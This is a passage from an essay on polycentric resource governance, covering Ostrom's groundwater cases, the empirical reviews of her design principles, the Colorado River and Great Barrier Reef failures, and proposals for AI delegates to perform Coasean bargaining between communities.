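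Ostrom explains the bargain with rounded figures. In her example, the landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet, the cities and companies pump 18,000, and they must cut the total to 22,000. A ruling for the landowners would leave them with 12,000 and the others with 10,000, while a ruling for the cities and companies would leave them with 18,000 and the landowners with 4,000. Cutting everyone's share by the same proportion gives the landowners 8,800 and the others 13,200. With an even chance of either ruling, the cities and companies could expect 14,000 on average. By accepting the compromise, they gave up 800 of that but avoided a long trial and the risk of losing 8,000.

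The users chose proportional cuts and justified them legally through a doctrine known as mutual prescription. Because they had overdrawn the basin for years, each had been openly taking water that belonged to the others. Each had therefore gained a right against all the rest, and none had priority. Within six months 30 of the 32 parties had signed, helped by one lawyer representing 16 of them. In December 1944 a judge made the agreement binding on everyone, including one company that never signed. The company appealed and lost.

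Every user received a fixed share that it could lease or sell. A state agency became the watermaster, the official monitor of the agreement, and the users paid two-thirds of the cost. In 1984 the Raymond Basin Management Board, made up of the pumpers' representatives, took over as watermaster.

West Basin, on the coast, was a harder case, with about 500 parties. Seawater was already seeping into wells near the shore, while people in inland towns such as Hawthorne thought their supply was safe. The users formed an association that commissioned surveys and sent its members a weekly newsletter. *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (Blomquist and Ostrom, 1985) identifies the crucial step as a clause under which nobody had to cut back until 80% of the parties had signed. Users could therefore sign early without the risk that rivals would keep pumping and take the water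 they saved. Pumping later fell to the basin's safe yield, and seawater did no further damage to the water quality.

The basins also affected one another, because water pumped upstream never reached the users below. Under a 1965 judgment, users in the upper San Gabriel valley must guarantee the lower part a minimum flow each year, and a three-member watermaster with members from both areas checks that it arrives. Like China's standards for rivers at provincial borders, this arrangement regulates only what crosses the boundary, so it is probably the part of this case that communities with different values could copy most easily.

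Blomquist (1992), in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California*, compared eight of the region's groundwater systems. Seven had working arrangements that had stopped the depletion, and none of the seven had needed to punish a user in almost 50 years. An attempt to apply the same formula along the Mojave River collapsed after ten years. In the successful systems, court-defined shares drove out many small pumpers, though nobody can say how many, because urban growth was displacing them anyway. Orange County, which taxes pumping instead of allotting shares, kept the most small pumpers.

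These users had help that two islands might lack. A state court could bind the company that refused to sign, a state agency measured the water, and an aqueduct from the Colorado River gave people who had to pump less another source of water.

### Which principles go with success

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested Ostrom's principles on 91 studies published after her book. The more detailed studies described 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, irrigation systems and other resources. For each case, the reviewers recorded whether management had succeeded and which principles were present. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven. The table shows how often each was present, excluding cases with unclear evidence.

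| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Burdens in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
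| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Freedom to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Having monitors matters less than whom they answer to. In Nepal, villagers at Jylachitti Forest hired, paid and supervised two guards. At Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, and the villagers had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people there were starting to take too much from the forest.

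The results for the last two principles offer only weak support for polycentric theory. Most failed cases also had freedom to organise and nested layers, and the link between nesting and success fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. These two principles concern how a group relates to other centres of power, which is the most important question for an archipelago, but the evidence is much stronger on how a community can govern itself.

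Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the same cases to study combinations of the principles. They counted a case as a success only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users had avoided serious conflict and mistrust. The 39 successes had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, and the 30 failures had 4.3. Between 83% and 100% of cases with more than nine principles succeeded, depending on the resource, compared with no more than 30% of cases with fewer than six.

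No single principle was enough for success. Locally suited rules and burdens proportional to benefits were common in successes and rare in failures, whatever the resource, and graduated penalties further improved the odds of success. Clear rules about who belongs matter more for fish, which move around, while accountable monitors matter more for forests and irrigation. However, only 27 cases had complete information, and the successful combinations changed when Baggio and colleagues made different assumptions about the missing data. Their evidence for adopting many principles together is therefore stronger than their evidence for any particular combination.

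### Selection bias and what experiments add

Both reviews depend on which cases researchers chose to write about. A village that never organised leaves few rules to study, and researchers may never visit one whose fishery collapsed long ago. Cox and colleagues also searched partly in the library of the Indiana University workshop that the Ostroms founded. Sixty of the 91 studies explicitly set out to assess the principles, so their authors knew what to look for, but that doesn't seem to have inflated the results. On a five-point scale of support for the principles, the studies that never mentioned them averaged 3.97, slightly above the 3.60 for those that did.

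Cause and effect are harder to separate. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is in trouble. Studies can also overstate how much good rules help. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful groups were communities of people who depended on one another, and that this explains why they could adopt such good rules. If so, strangers who copy the rules may not get the same results.

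Experiments can help here because researchers decide which groups get which rules. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) takes its title from Hobbes, who thought that agreements were only words unless someone could enforce them. In the experiment, groups of eight students repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool whose returns fell as the group put more into it. When each student had 25 tokens and they could not talk, they earned 21% of the most that the pool could yield. A single discussion raised this to 55%, and repeated discussions raised it to 73%, although no one enforced their promises.

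Fines alone did little good. Students who could pay to fine each other but could not talk earned 37%, and just 9% after fees and fines. Groups that talked once and then chose to set up fines earned 90% after those costs. Groups that choose fines may be more cooperative to begin with, but groups that talked once still earned 67% after costs when the researchers imposed the fines. Enforcement helped, as Hobbes argued, but it worked much better when it backed an agreement the students had made themselves.

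Students playing for small sums are in a very different situation from farmers whose well is drying up. A 2021 field trial by Tara Slough and colleagues comes closer to real conditions. In six countries, they introduced community monitoring of forests and water in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared these with 347 others. Most of the communities adopted the monitoring, and it modestly reduced use of the resource. This partly answers the objection about selection, because the monitoring worked even though outsiders started it. But the trial lasted about a year and tested only one of Ostrom's principles.

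### Users who disagree about what is right

Nearly all these people wanted the same thing, such as water or fish, and feared losing it. Ostrom observed that the users in her long-lasting cases shared a past, expected to share a future, and did not differ greatly in wealth, ethnicity or anything else that could divide them strongly, whereas value communities by definition differ in their values.

Studies of more mixed groups are fairly encouraging. In a 2001 study, George Varughese and Elinor Ostrom compared 18 groups of forest users in Nepal and found that differences of wealth, caste and ethnicity did not strongly predict how well a group worked together. In 2004, Amy Poteete and Ostrom concluded from a wider set of forest studies that some kinds of difference do not harm some kinds of cooperation, and that good rules can compensate for other differences. Cox and colleagues still consider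 differences among users clearly important in many cases. On Chilika Lake in India, competition between traditional fishing communities and newcomers culminated in the shooting of four people in 1999.

But people can differ in caste or ethnicity and still share values. Two Nepali villagers of different castes may both want the forest to survive and disagree only about who gets the firewood. Religion is more directly involved in an older example, from Valencia, where the Christian king James I ordered people to keep sharing irrigation water by the old customs after he took the city from its Muslim rulers in 1238. Water rules can evidently outlast a change of faith, though Christians and Muslims did not make these rules together as equals.

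The Raymond Basin settlement depended on features that a moral dispute usually lacks. Everyone accepted that pumping had to fall to a level an engineer could estimate, and water is easily divided, so each user could give up about 27%. Louisiana would not regard a 27% cut in mailed abortion pills as a fair settlement. Graduated penalties also work less well in moral disputes. A small fine may be enough to make a farmer comply again if he accepts the rule and broke it in a dry week, but a doctor who thinks the rule itself is wrong will pay the fine and keep breaking the rule.

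The islands could therefore use Ostrom's principles to manage smoke, fish and groundwater, even if they despised each other's way of life, as long as they kept those matters separate from their other disagreements. A joint broadcasting council could also divide up frequencies or set hours when signals must not cross the water, but it could not expect the same method to settle whether a film is wicked.

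Agreements between American states provide some evidence about larger units. Tanya Heikkila, Edella Schlager and Mark Davis used Ostrom's work in 2011 to study how interstate river compacts link institutions at different levels. The Pecos River compact shows why such links can be fragile. Texas and New Mexico signed it in 1948 and gave each state one vote on the commission, which then deadlocked over how much water New Mexico owed. Texas sued in 1974. The Supreme Court refused to add a tie-breaking vote because the states had never agreed to one, but in 1987 it found that New Mexico had delivered 340,100 acre-feet too little since 1950. The following year it appointed a river master to calculate annually what New Mexico owed. The remedy resembles the one in the Raymond Basin, but it again came from a court that both sides obeyed, and the states were disputing arithmetic and money rather than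 how people should live.

AI abundance could weaken one motive for cooperation by making people less dependent on the resources they share. Several studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed found that people manage a resource better when they depend on it, and one study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation where ties to towns and markets were closer. An island that can desalinate all the water it wants has little reason to help manage a shared aquifer. But its neighbours may no longer need the aquifer either, and substitutes can relieve pressure on a resource, as when imported water made it easier for users around Los Angeles to pump less. Abundance is most dangerous for cooperation when only one side has a substitute, because that side can then damage the resource with little harm to itself.

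Cheap AI monitoring would make it easier to check who takes what, but the accountability of monitors was one of the features that best separated successes from failures. If one island owned the sensors and the software that interprets their data, the others would be in the position of the villagers at Dhulikhel. A joint board could instead own the system, let each island inspect the data, and require every island's consent to change how the software counts.

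## Where polycentric governance failed

If a joint board needs every island's consent, any one island can halt it. Polycentric arrangements have also failed in other ways, and Ostrom devoted a chapter of *Governing the Commons* to cases that ended badly.

### Failures in Ostrom's own book

In one of these cases, groundwater users in the Mojave Desert, northeast of Los Angeles, had the same state laws and courts as the users who saved the Raymond and West basins, two of the successes Elinor Ostrom documented. Their water agency also hired a lawyer who had worked on West Basin. The agency went to court in 1966 to settle everyone's pumping rights but gave up in 1974, leaving pumping unlimited.

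San Bernardino County is larger than nine of the states. Fifteen groundwater basins lie beneath it, some linked by the mostly underground Mojave River and others separate. Some founders of the regional water agency wanted it only to buy water from northern California and resell it, but most of its first elected members expected it to manage the whole region. These members treated the region as one overdrawn basin and negotiated mainly with large pumpers. In 1964 the agency called the overdraft an "unquestionable fact", but a state report that year found no overdraft in two of the large sub-basins. The water users had no association in which to discuss the disagreement, so they fought over it in recall elections.

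Ostrom found three of her eight principles in the Mojave: users had a say in the rules, could take disputes to court, and were free to organise. The other five were missing: clear boundaries, rules that fitted local conditions, monitoring, graduated penalties and nested layers. California law gives anyone who asks much of what the users already had, but to get the other five, the users first had to agree on what they were sharing.

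Later events support her diagnosis. The city of Barstow sued upstream water users in 1990. In 1996 a judge divided the area into five parts, set limits for each, and required some to let water pass to the next. California's supreme court upheld most of the ruling in 2000 but exempted some farmers who had refused to sign the settlement.

In the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, fishers hauled in half-mile nets from a beach with room for two at a time. They devised a rotation that gave every net a turn at the best spot and the best hour. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years there without seeing a dispute about whose turn it was, although three men were murdered during his stay. The rotation suited about 20 nets. A 1933 law froze the number at 32, but officials did not enforce it, and by 1945 the village had 71. In the 1960s two faction leaders got politicians to approve 24 more, which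 brought the total to 108. The other fishers tried to restart the sequence at net 1 before the newcomers' turn came. Both sides launched at once and fought at sea until armed police arrived. By 1971 the average net went out seven times a year. The villagers had good rules for taking turns, but they could not keep newcomers out because anyone who lost a local dispute could appeal to a member of parliament.

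At Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, the government encouraged trawlers in the 1970s and rarely enforced the rule that they stay three miles offshore. By 1983 six groups, including spear-fishers and charter captains, were competing for about the same total catch as before. Any limit would have hurt some groups more than others, and the cooperative that had tried to mediate had disappeared.

None of the clear failures had more than three of Ostrom's principles. She had derived the principles from the successful cases and scored the failures herself, so the later reviews of other researchers' cases are a better test.

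### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to more than 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. In 1922 the states' negotiators signed a compact that divided the river at Lee Ferry in northern Arizona. The Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) each got the right to use 7.5 million acre-feet a year, and the Lower Basin could take another million. A 1944 treaty added 1.5 million for Mexico, bringing the total to 17.5 million. The negotiators thought that about 16.4 million flowed past Lee Ferry in an average year, but their records came from an unusually wet period. Eric Kuhn and John Fleck argue in *Science Be Dammed* (2019) that the negotiators also ignored lower estimates available at the time. Since 2000 the flow has averaged about 12.4 million acre-feet a year.

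The compact has no clear rule for sharing a shortage. The Upper Basin states agreed not to "cause" the flow at Lee Ferry to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. Lower Basin states read this as a duty to deliver 7.5 million acre-feet a year, plus half of Mexico's water. At an average flow of 12.4 million, that leaves the Upper Basin 4.15 million, or 55% of its share on paper. At 11 million, it would leave 2.75 million. The Upper Basin states reply that a warming climate is causing the decline, so they have not broken the agreement. Under either reading, one side bears all of any further loss. The Upper Basin states were more careful when they divided their own water in 1948, allotting most of it by percentages because they did not know how much they would have.

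The negotiators left out the tribes, except for a sentence preserving the federal government's obligations to them. Yet the Supreme Court had held in 1908 that creating a reservation also reserves water for it, so many tribal rights are older than those of the cities that now use the river. By a 2021 estimate, 22 of the basin's 30 tribes held recognised rights to about 3.2 million acre-feet a year, roughly a quarter of the recent flow. Many lack the canals and pipes to use their share. Other users take the water these tribes leave in the river, usually without paying for it, and have had little reason to change this quickly. For some tribes, the dispute is about more than the amount of water. In November 2025, the Colorado River Indian Tribes recognised the river as a legal person under tribal law.

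The Colorado River states' main rules for sharing shortages date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. In June 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams, gave the states 60 days to find cuts of 2 to 4 million acre-feet a year and suggested it might otherwise act alone. The states missed the deadline, but the bureau did not impose cuts on that scale. The next year the Lower Basin states offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, mostly in return for about $1.2 billion of federal money.

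Talks on new rules for the Colorado River took place mostly behind closed doors, with few official records, according to Rothberg (2026), in *The Colorado River enters the courts*. The talks deadlocked, and on 21 August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) issued its own ten-year framework, with detailed rules for the first two years. Combined storage in Lakes Powell and Mead, the two main reservoirs, was then at its lowest since before Powell began filling in 1963. The draft framework allowed cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year in the Lower Basin and spared the Upper Basin mandatory cuts for now, according to Yu, Pineda and Peterson (2026), in *Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal*. The Lower Basin must give up 1.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028. Arizona's part is 760,000 acre-feet, about 27% of its share of the river, according to ABC15's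 *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026).

Nevada sued first over the federal Colorado River plan, although its chief negotiator had warned against litigation for years. Arizona moved to join the case in October (Casanova 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). Mexico had accepted two years of cuts in September (Hibbert 2026, *U.S. and Mexico Reach Colorado River Deal*). That agreement needed only two governments, which already had a joint commission and a treaty rule that, in a severe drought, Mexico's share falls in the same proportion as American use.

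As of 4 December 2026, the seven Colorado River states had no agreement. Arizona, California and Nevada had sent the federal government their own draft, but *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (Hager, 2026) reported that California's big farm and city water agencies still disagreed about the cuts.

### The Great Barrier Reef

The Colorado River's problems are plainly visible in its reservoirs. The number of institutions governing the Great Barrier Reef grew while their ability to protect it declined.

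Australia created a federal authority in 1975 to run a marine park over most of the Great Barrier Reef. The state of Queensland governs the coast, where sediment and fertiliser wash from farms into the sea, and UNESCO's World Heritage Committee has monitored the reef since 1981. Regional catchment groups, agreements with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander owners, and local advisory committees came later. Tiffany Morrison (2017), in *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef*, followed this system through interviews, employment data and organisational records. She found that by 2011 it had a robust polycentric structure that dealt with threats from the sea, the land and the global climate.

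Morrison also found at least ten types of change from 2005 onwards that weakened or redirected the system while leaving most of its structure in place. Some were drift, in which rules stay the same while conditions change, as when the sea warmed and a mining boom brought more ports and ships. Others threatened conversion, in which people in power turn an existing body to new purposes. In January 2014 the park authority allowed a coal port to dump up to 3 million cubic metres of dredged mud in the park. Morrison warns that growing complexity can hide a loss of effectiveness. The reef had many plans and committees, yet Glenn De'ath and colleagues (2012), in *The 27-year decline of coral cover on the Great Barrier Reef and its causes*, found that coral cover had halved since 1985. In 2016 heat killed about 30% of the remaining coral in shallow water. Fast-growing corals later recovered strongly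 in places, until new heatwaves killed many of them.

Polycentric governance isn't to blame for all of this. Britain closed the waters around the Chagos Islands to commercial fishing in 2010. A single government controlled them and hardly anyone lived nearby, but the heat of 2015 and 2016 killed much of the coral there too. Having several centres of authority also helped the Great Barrier Reef. The World Heritage Committee threatened to list the reef as "in danger", the port abandoned its plan, and in 2015 Australia banned that kind of dumping in the park.

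### How these systems fail

A fixed division breaks down when the resource shrinks or the number of users grows. Drought undermined the Colorado compact, and growth in the number of users undermined Mawelle's rotation. Polycentric scholars can answer that Ostrom's principles already cover this problem, because under them rules should suit local conditions and users should be able to change them. Central governments also make the mistake of fixing divisions. In 1987 China gave each province along the Yellow River a fixed quota, and in 1997 the river failed to reach the sea on 226 days. In Australia's Murray–Darling basin, by contrast, most irrigators own a share of the available water, and officials announce each season how much water that share provides. Whether a rule adjusts to changing conditions seems to matter more here than who writes it.

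A central authority has a clearer advantage when someone has to replace a bad rule. Amending the 1922 compact would take the consent of all seven states, and none is obliged to give it. In 1999 China put one commission in charge of releases from the Yellow River's main dams without needing any province's consent, and the river has not run dry since. But Soviet planners had similar power over the rivers that feed the Aral Sea, and they used it to divert water to cotton fields. By 1990 the sea had lost nearly half its area. The fishing towns on its shores had no veto over the diversions, and their experience gives small communities with unusual values good reason to want one.

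Consensus can also work if people meet often and see results early. At Gal Oya, an irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka, officials had tried to impose cooperation on farmers who distrusted them and each other. Organisers then started with small shared problems, and farmers later built four levels of organisation that made most decisions by consensus. Ostrom still rated the arrangement fragile.

In a 2010 article on climate change, Elinor Ostrom advised against waiting for everyone, since cities and regions can act before any global treaty. Mexico and the three Lower Basin states have done something like this on the Colorado River. But those who hold out share the benefits of sacrifices made by those who act first.

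The party that suffers least from delay gains the most by holding out. In 1968 Arizona needed California's votes in Congress for a canal to Phoenix and Tucson, and California agreed on the condition that its claims came first in a shortage. Arizona had few votes and a growing population, so it accepted. It now bears 61% of the Lower Basin's cuts.

In *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, Tiffany Morrison, Neil Adger, Katrina Brown and colleagues (2019) argue that research on polycentric systems has neglected such inequalities. They distinguish the power to design rules, the power to decide how rules work in practice, and the power to frame the problem. The Mojave agency tried to use the power to frame when it declared the overdraft beyond question. Mawelle fits Kukathas's warning that local elites can also capture the centre, because its faction leaders won by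 appealing to higher authorities over the other villagers.

Responsibility can also be divided among so many bodies that none has to answer for a failure. CalMatters' *Band-Aid, not a cure* (2026) reported that no single state, water agency or federal official had shown "the power, or the will" to end the Colorado River deadlock. At the Great Barrier Reef, the park authority is responsible for the coral, Queensland regulates the farms, and other officials approve the coal mines. Defenders of polycentric governance see overlapping authority as insurance against any one body's failure, and the dispute over dredged mud partly supports them.

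Canada's experience shows that giving one body responsibility is not enough. Its federal fisheries department managed the whole Atlantic coast under uniform rules and gave little weight to the villages' own rules. When it began licensing fishers, people took out licences in case it later limited the number available. Between 1974 and 1980 the number of registered fishers in Newfoundland rose from 15,351 to 35,080, although by one estimate cited by Ostrom only 11,197 were fishing. In 1992 the department had to close the northern cod fishery because the stock had collapsed, and some 30,000 people lost their work. Inshore fishers had been warning for years that their catches were falling. A single responsible body does better when it also has the right information and enough power, as in 2004, when Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority raised the share of the park closed to fishing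 from under 5% to a third.

Finally, people negotiate seriously only if failing to agree has consequences. If a state would lose 300,000 acre-feet under a deal and 500,000 under a plan imposed by the federal government, it should hold out if it thinks the chance of such a plan is below 60%. After the empty threat of 2022, a state could reasonably have put the chance much lower. When the government did act in 2026, it ordered cuts only in the Lower Basin, where its legal powers are strongest, whereas every pumper in the Raymond Basin had faced the same judge. The three states facing cuts have a joint draft agreement, which the other four have not joined.

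One reply is that a system without a working court or other common forum isn't fully polycentric. Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby (2019), in *Polycentric Systems of Governance*, similarly distinguish systems that only have many centres from those that function as a whole. The distinction is useful, but it can make the theory impossible to refute if scholars apply it only after a system has failed. McGinnis's definition avoids this because it leaves out results. Central governments have a similar problem. The Bureau of Reclamation, for example, had a fallback in 2022 and chose not to use it.

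### What abundance would change

Cheap energy and construction could end the Colorado River's shortage. Desalinating seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so replacing the Lower Basin's entire 1.25 million acre-feet would take about 5.4 terawatt-hours a year, or two-thirds of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Coastal cities could drink that water and leave their share of the river to Arizona. San Diego already has a large desalination plant and buys water from farmers, and a 2026 headline reads "San Diego region in 'good shape' despite Colorado River water cuts" (Trevellyan, 2026).

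The Mojave water users' agency was entitled to 50,800 acre-feet a year from northern California. When Ostrom wrote, nobody had found an acceptable plan for distributing the water and paying for it, so it flowed past the Mojave to better-organised users elsewhere. Abundance would make a distribution system cheaper, but someone would still have to decide who got the water. Desalination also cannot replace a reef or satisfy people who regard a river as a person.

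Rapid growth would also make fixed divisions go out of date sooner. If two islands agreed on a limit for each factory and the number of factories then rose a thousandfold, the limit would protect nobody. An agreement on shares of a total that scientists re-estimate every year would last longer, if both islands trusted the scientists.

More money would make it easier to buy out holdouts, as the federal government did in the Lower Basin in 2023. But if holding out reliably gets communities paid, more of them will do it. Wealth also makes it easier to wait. A tribe or farming town that does not depend on this year's water can turn down a bad offer, which should make settlements fairer, but rich neighbours can also let a deadlock run for decades.

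AI monitoring could make it harder for officials to shift blame. On the Great Barrier Reef, however, scientists had identified the main threats long before 2016, but no body had both the duty and the power to act on them. Wealth does not make up for the lack of such a body. When islands share no court, one that refuses to negotiate faces consequences only if the others can impose them, and a threat to stop trading weakens as islands become self-sufficient.

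## AI agents as negotiators between communities

The Colorado River states have teams of lawyers and engineers to negotiate for them, but most people who suffer from a spillover never negotiate at all. Villagers living under another island's smoke would have to find out who was causing it, agree on what to ask for, negotiate a deal, and make sure the other side kept to it. Economists call the burdens of these steps transaction costs. Some writers expect AI to remove most of these costs, because every person or community could have an AI delegate, an AI agent that negotiates or acts on their behalf.

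### Coase's argument in numbers

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) to the usual view that whoever causes harm should pay for it or stop. Stopping coal smoke, for example, also harms the people who burn the coal, so a court or legislature has to choose which side will bear a loss.

Suppose the power station is worth 100 to the Christian island and its smoke costs the neighbouring farmers 140. Closing it would leave the two islands 40 better off in total. If the Christians have the right to burn coal, the farmers can pay them 120 to stop, and each side gains 20. If the farmers have the right to clean air, the Christians would have to pay them at least 140 to keep burning coal, which is more than the station is worth to them, so they close it. The station closes in both cases, but the farmers have to pay only if the Christians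 have the right to burn coal.

If bargaining costs 60, a deal that gains only 40 is no longer worth making, so the smoke continues when the Christians hold the right. If AI delegates cut the cost to 10, the deal goes ahead and leaves 30 to share. The entitlement therefore matters much more when bargaining is expensive. Had the farmers held the right, the station would have closed without negotiation. But if the station were worth 140 and the smoke did 100 in damage, giving the farmers the right would close a station worth keeping. When bargaining costs little, the islands can correct a badly chosen entitlement by making a deal.

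Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the raiser is liable, he must pay the farmer $3 to keep it, and if he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so he will keep it only if the extra meat is worth more. Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a simple duty to compensate would not. When a field earns the farmer $2 a year and the cattle would do $3 of damage there, both gain if the raiser pays the farmer $2.50 to leave it unplanted.

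Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing "very unrealistic". He thought direct regulation might cost less than bargaining when smoke affects many people.

Even if bargaining costs nothing, the outcome may depend on who holds the right at the start. Poor people cannot offer much, and people often demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. If the farmers can afford only 60 for clean air but would want 140 to part with it, a station worth 100 to the Christians stays open when the Christians hold the right and closes when the farmers do. Abundance should shrink the part of this gap that comes from poverty, but the part that comes from attachment will probably remain, and a value community is likely to be strongly attached to whatever sets it apart.

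### Krier's proposal

The fullest plan for using AI in this way comes from Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. His scheme works roughly like this:

1. Each person has a delegate that learns their preferences through conversation and experience. It might know that they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays.
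2. The delegate turns those preferences into prices. If a child in the house has asthma, it asks a high fee from diesel trucks that want to use the street.
3. A delivery company's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and chooses the cheaper one. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, the other delegates drop their prices to clear the road.
4. People who face the same harm bargain together. The delegates of 10,000 residents could almost instantly agree on a joint price for letting a factory pollute more.
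5. Automatic payments and reputation systems enforce most deals, with courts behind them.

Under Krier's proposal, the state would still define rights, enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks, which he thinks nobody should be able to buy or sell. Governments or charities would provide a basic AI delegate for anyone who couldn't afford one.

If a developer needs every homeowner on a street to agree, any one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes that the owners pool their delegates in a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and the software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every owner gets the same price. Krier argues that owners then gain nothing by inflating their figures and risk losing the deal.

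When everyone must agree, paying each owner the highest figure any of them reports can still reward exaggeration. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the developer would pay up to 100 in total. If each receives the highest figure, the group asks for 90. The third owner could report 33 instead, raising the total to 99, and collect an extra 3. An auction can prevent this by setting the price from a losing bid, which works if the developer needs any three of eight plots. With a single site and a veto for everyone, there is no losing bid to use. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved more generally in 1990 that as the number of people with a veto grows, the chance of a deal can fall towards zero, even when the project is almost certainly worthwhile.

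Krier adds two protections. Owners would pay tax on the price they name, so at a rate of 1%, someone who claims a house is worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. A group that blocks a project would also have to compensate the people who lose by the delay. These measures should discourage bluffing, but they would also penalize people whose high valuations are sincere. For example, a congregation that would not sell its cemetery at any price would owe more tax than it could ever pay.

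Krier would settle matters such as the character of a neighbourhood by vote rather than by price, with one vote per person regardless of wealth. This is sensible within a town, but between islands it would let the more populous one outvote the other. The two islands would also first have to agree on which matters to settle by vote.

The proposal suits the 10,000 residents much better than the seven Colorado River states. The residents' main problem is organising, which delegates could do for them. The states already have negotiators, and faster talks would not settle who should bear the loss.

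### Markets full of agents

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines the same prospect from an economic perspective. Agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. They can also run many negotiations at once and start them early, since nobody has to sit through them. The chapter's example is opening talks in January 2026 about a holiday rental for the summer of 2027.

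Cheap agents could also make better market rules practical, such as deferred acceptance, a matching procedure from 1962. Applicants apply to their first choice, each institution provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, and rejected applicants apply to their next choice until no applications remain. No applicant and institution then prefer each other to their final matches. People find it tiring to make the long rankings this procedure needs, but an agent could work one out from a few paragraphs of description. An archipelago could use the procedure to match people who leave one community with other communities willing to take them, although it could not help someone whom every community refused.

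Agents could also ask questions that are awkward for people to ask themselves. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that a job applicant's agent could ask about maternity leave under an agreed rule that stops the employer from holding the question against her. Similarly, agents for two hostile communities could find out whether a compromise was possible without the communities' leaders having to admit they had asked.

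The main risk the chapter raises about agents is that using them may benefit each user individually but harm users as a group. If sending a tailored job application takes no effort, employers receive far too many to read. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulation of this problem, in which customers' agents contact tradespeople. When every customer had an agent, tradespeople received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and the total benefit fell by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. This was a blog experiment with invented preferences, so the exact figures matter little, but free messages between communities could clearly crowd out the few important ones. A community could even flood its neighbour with messages deliberately, using thousands of agents that pretend to represent different people.

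It also matters who supplies the delegate. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. Borrowed agents may work more smoothly but favour the platform. Rothschild warns in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that large platforms could keep communication costs high by restricting which agents may talk to each other. A strict community could restrict its members' agents in the same way. If the elders supply the only approved delegate, the girl who wants to leave the Christian island has no agent to negotiate for her.

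### Private information, power and things not for sale

Even when negotiating through an AI delegate is free, the delegate can have a reason to mislead. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that this alone can prevent worthwhile deals. Suppose one island owns the right to burn coal and another might buy it. The right is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to each island, and neither knows the other's value. The seller gains by overstating its value, and the buyer by understating its own. If both may walk away and no outsider contributes money, no bargaining procedure can ensure a sale every time the buyer values the right more than the seller does. A more capable delegate cannot avoid this problem, because the proof covers every possible procedure.

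In this example, even the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. One simple game that achieves this has each side name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the right at 50 does best to ask for about 58. A buyer who values it at 70 does best to offer 55, so they make no deal, although both would have gained at a price of 60. A buyer who values it at 80 offers about 62, and they trade at 60. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail this way, but these are the sales that would have gained the least, so the islands lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

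The loss can be larger in other cases. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) finds that efficient trade is possible under some assumptions about how people value money and the good that differ from the theorem's. The problem also disappears if the two ranges do not overlap. For example, if everyone knows that the smoke costs the farmers at least 120 and that the station is worth at most 110, a price of 115 always works.

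AI could narrow those ranges, for instance by estimating crop damage accurately. Delegates might also be able to prove some of their claims, which the theorem assumes they can't do. Two islands could give their accounts to a program that reveals only whether a deal is possible and then deletes everything. This could work well for a power company's profits, but a community has no comparable records of how much it hates a film.

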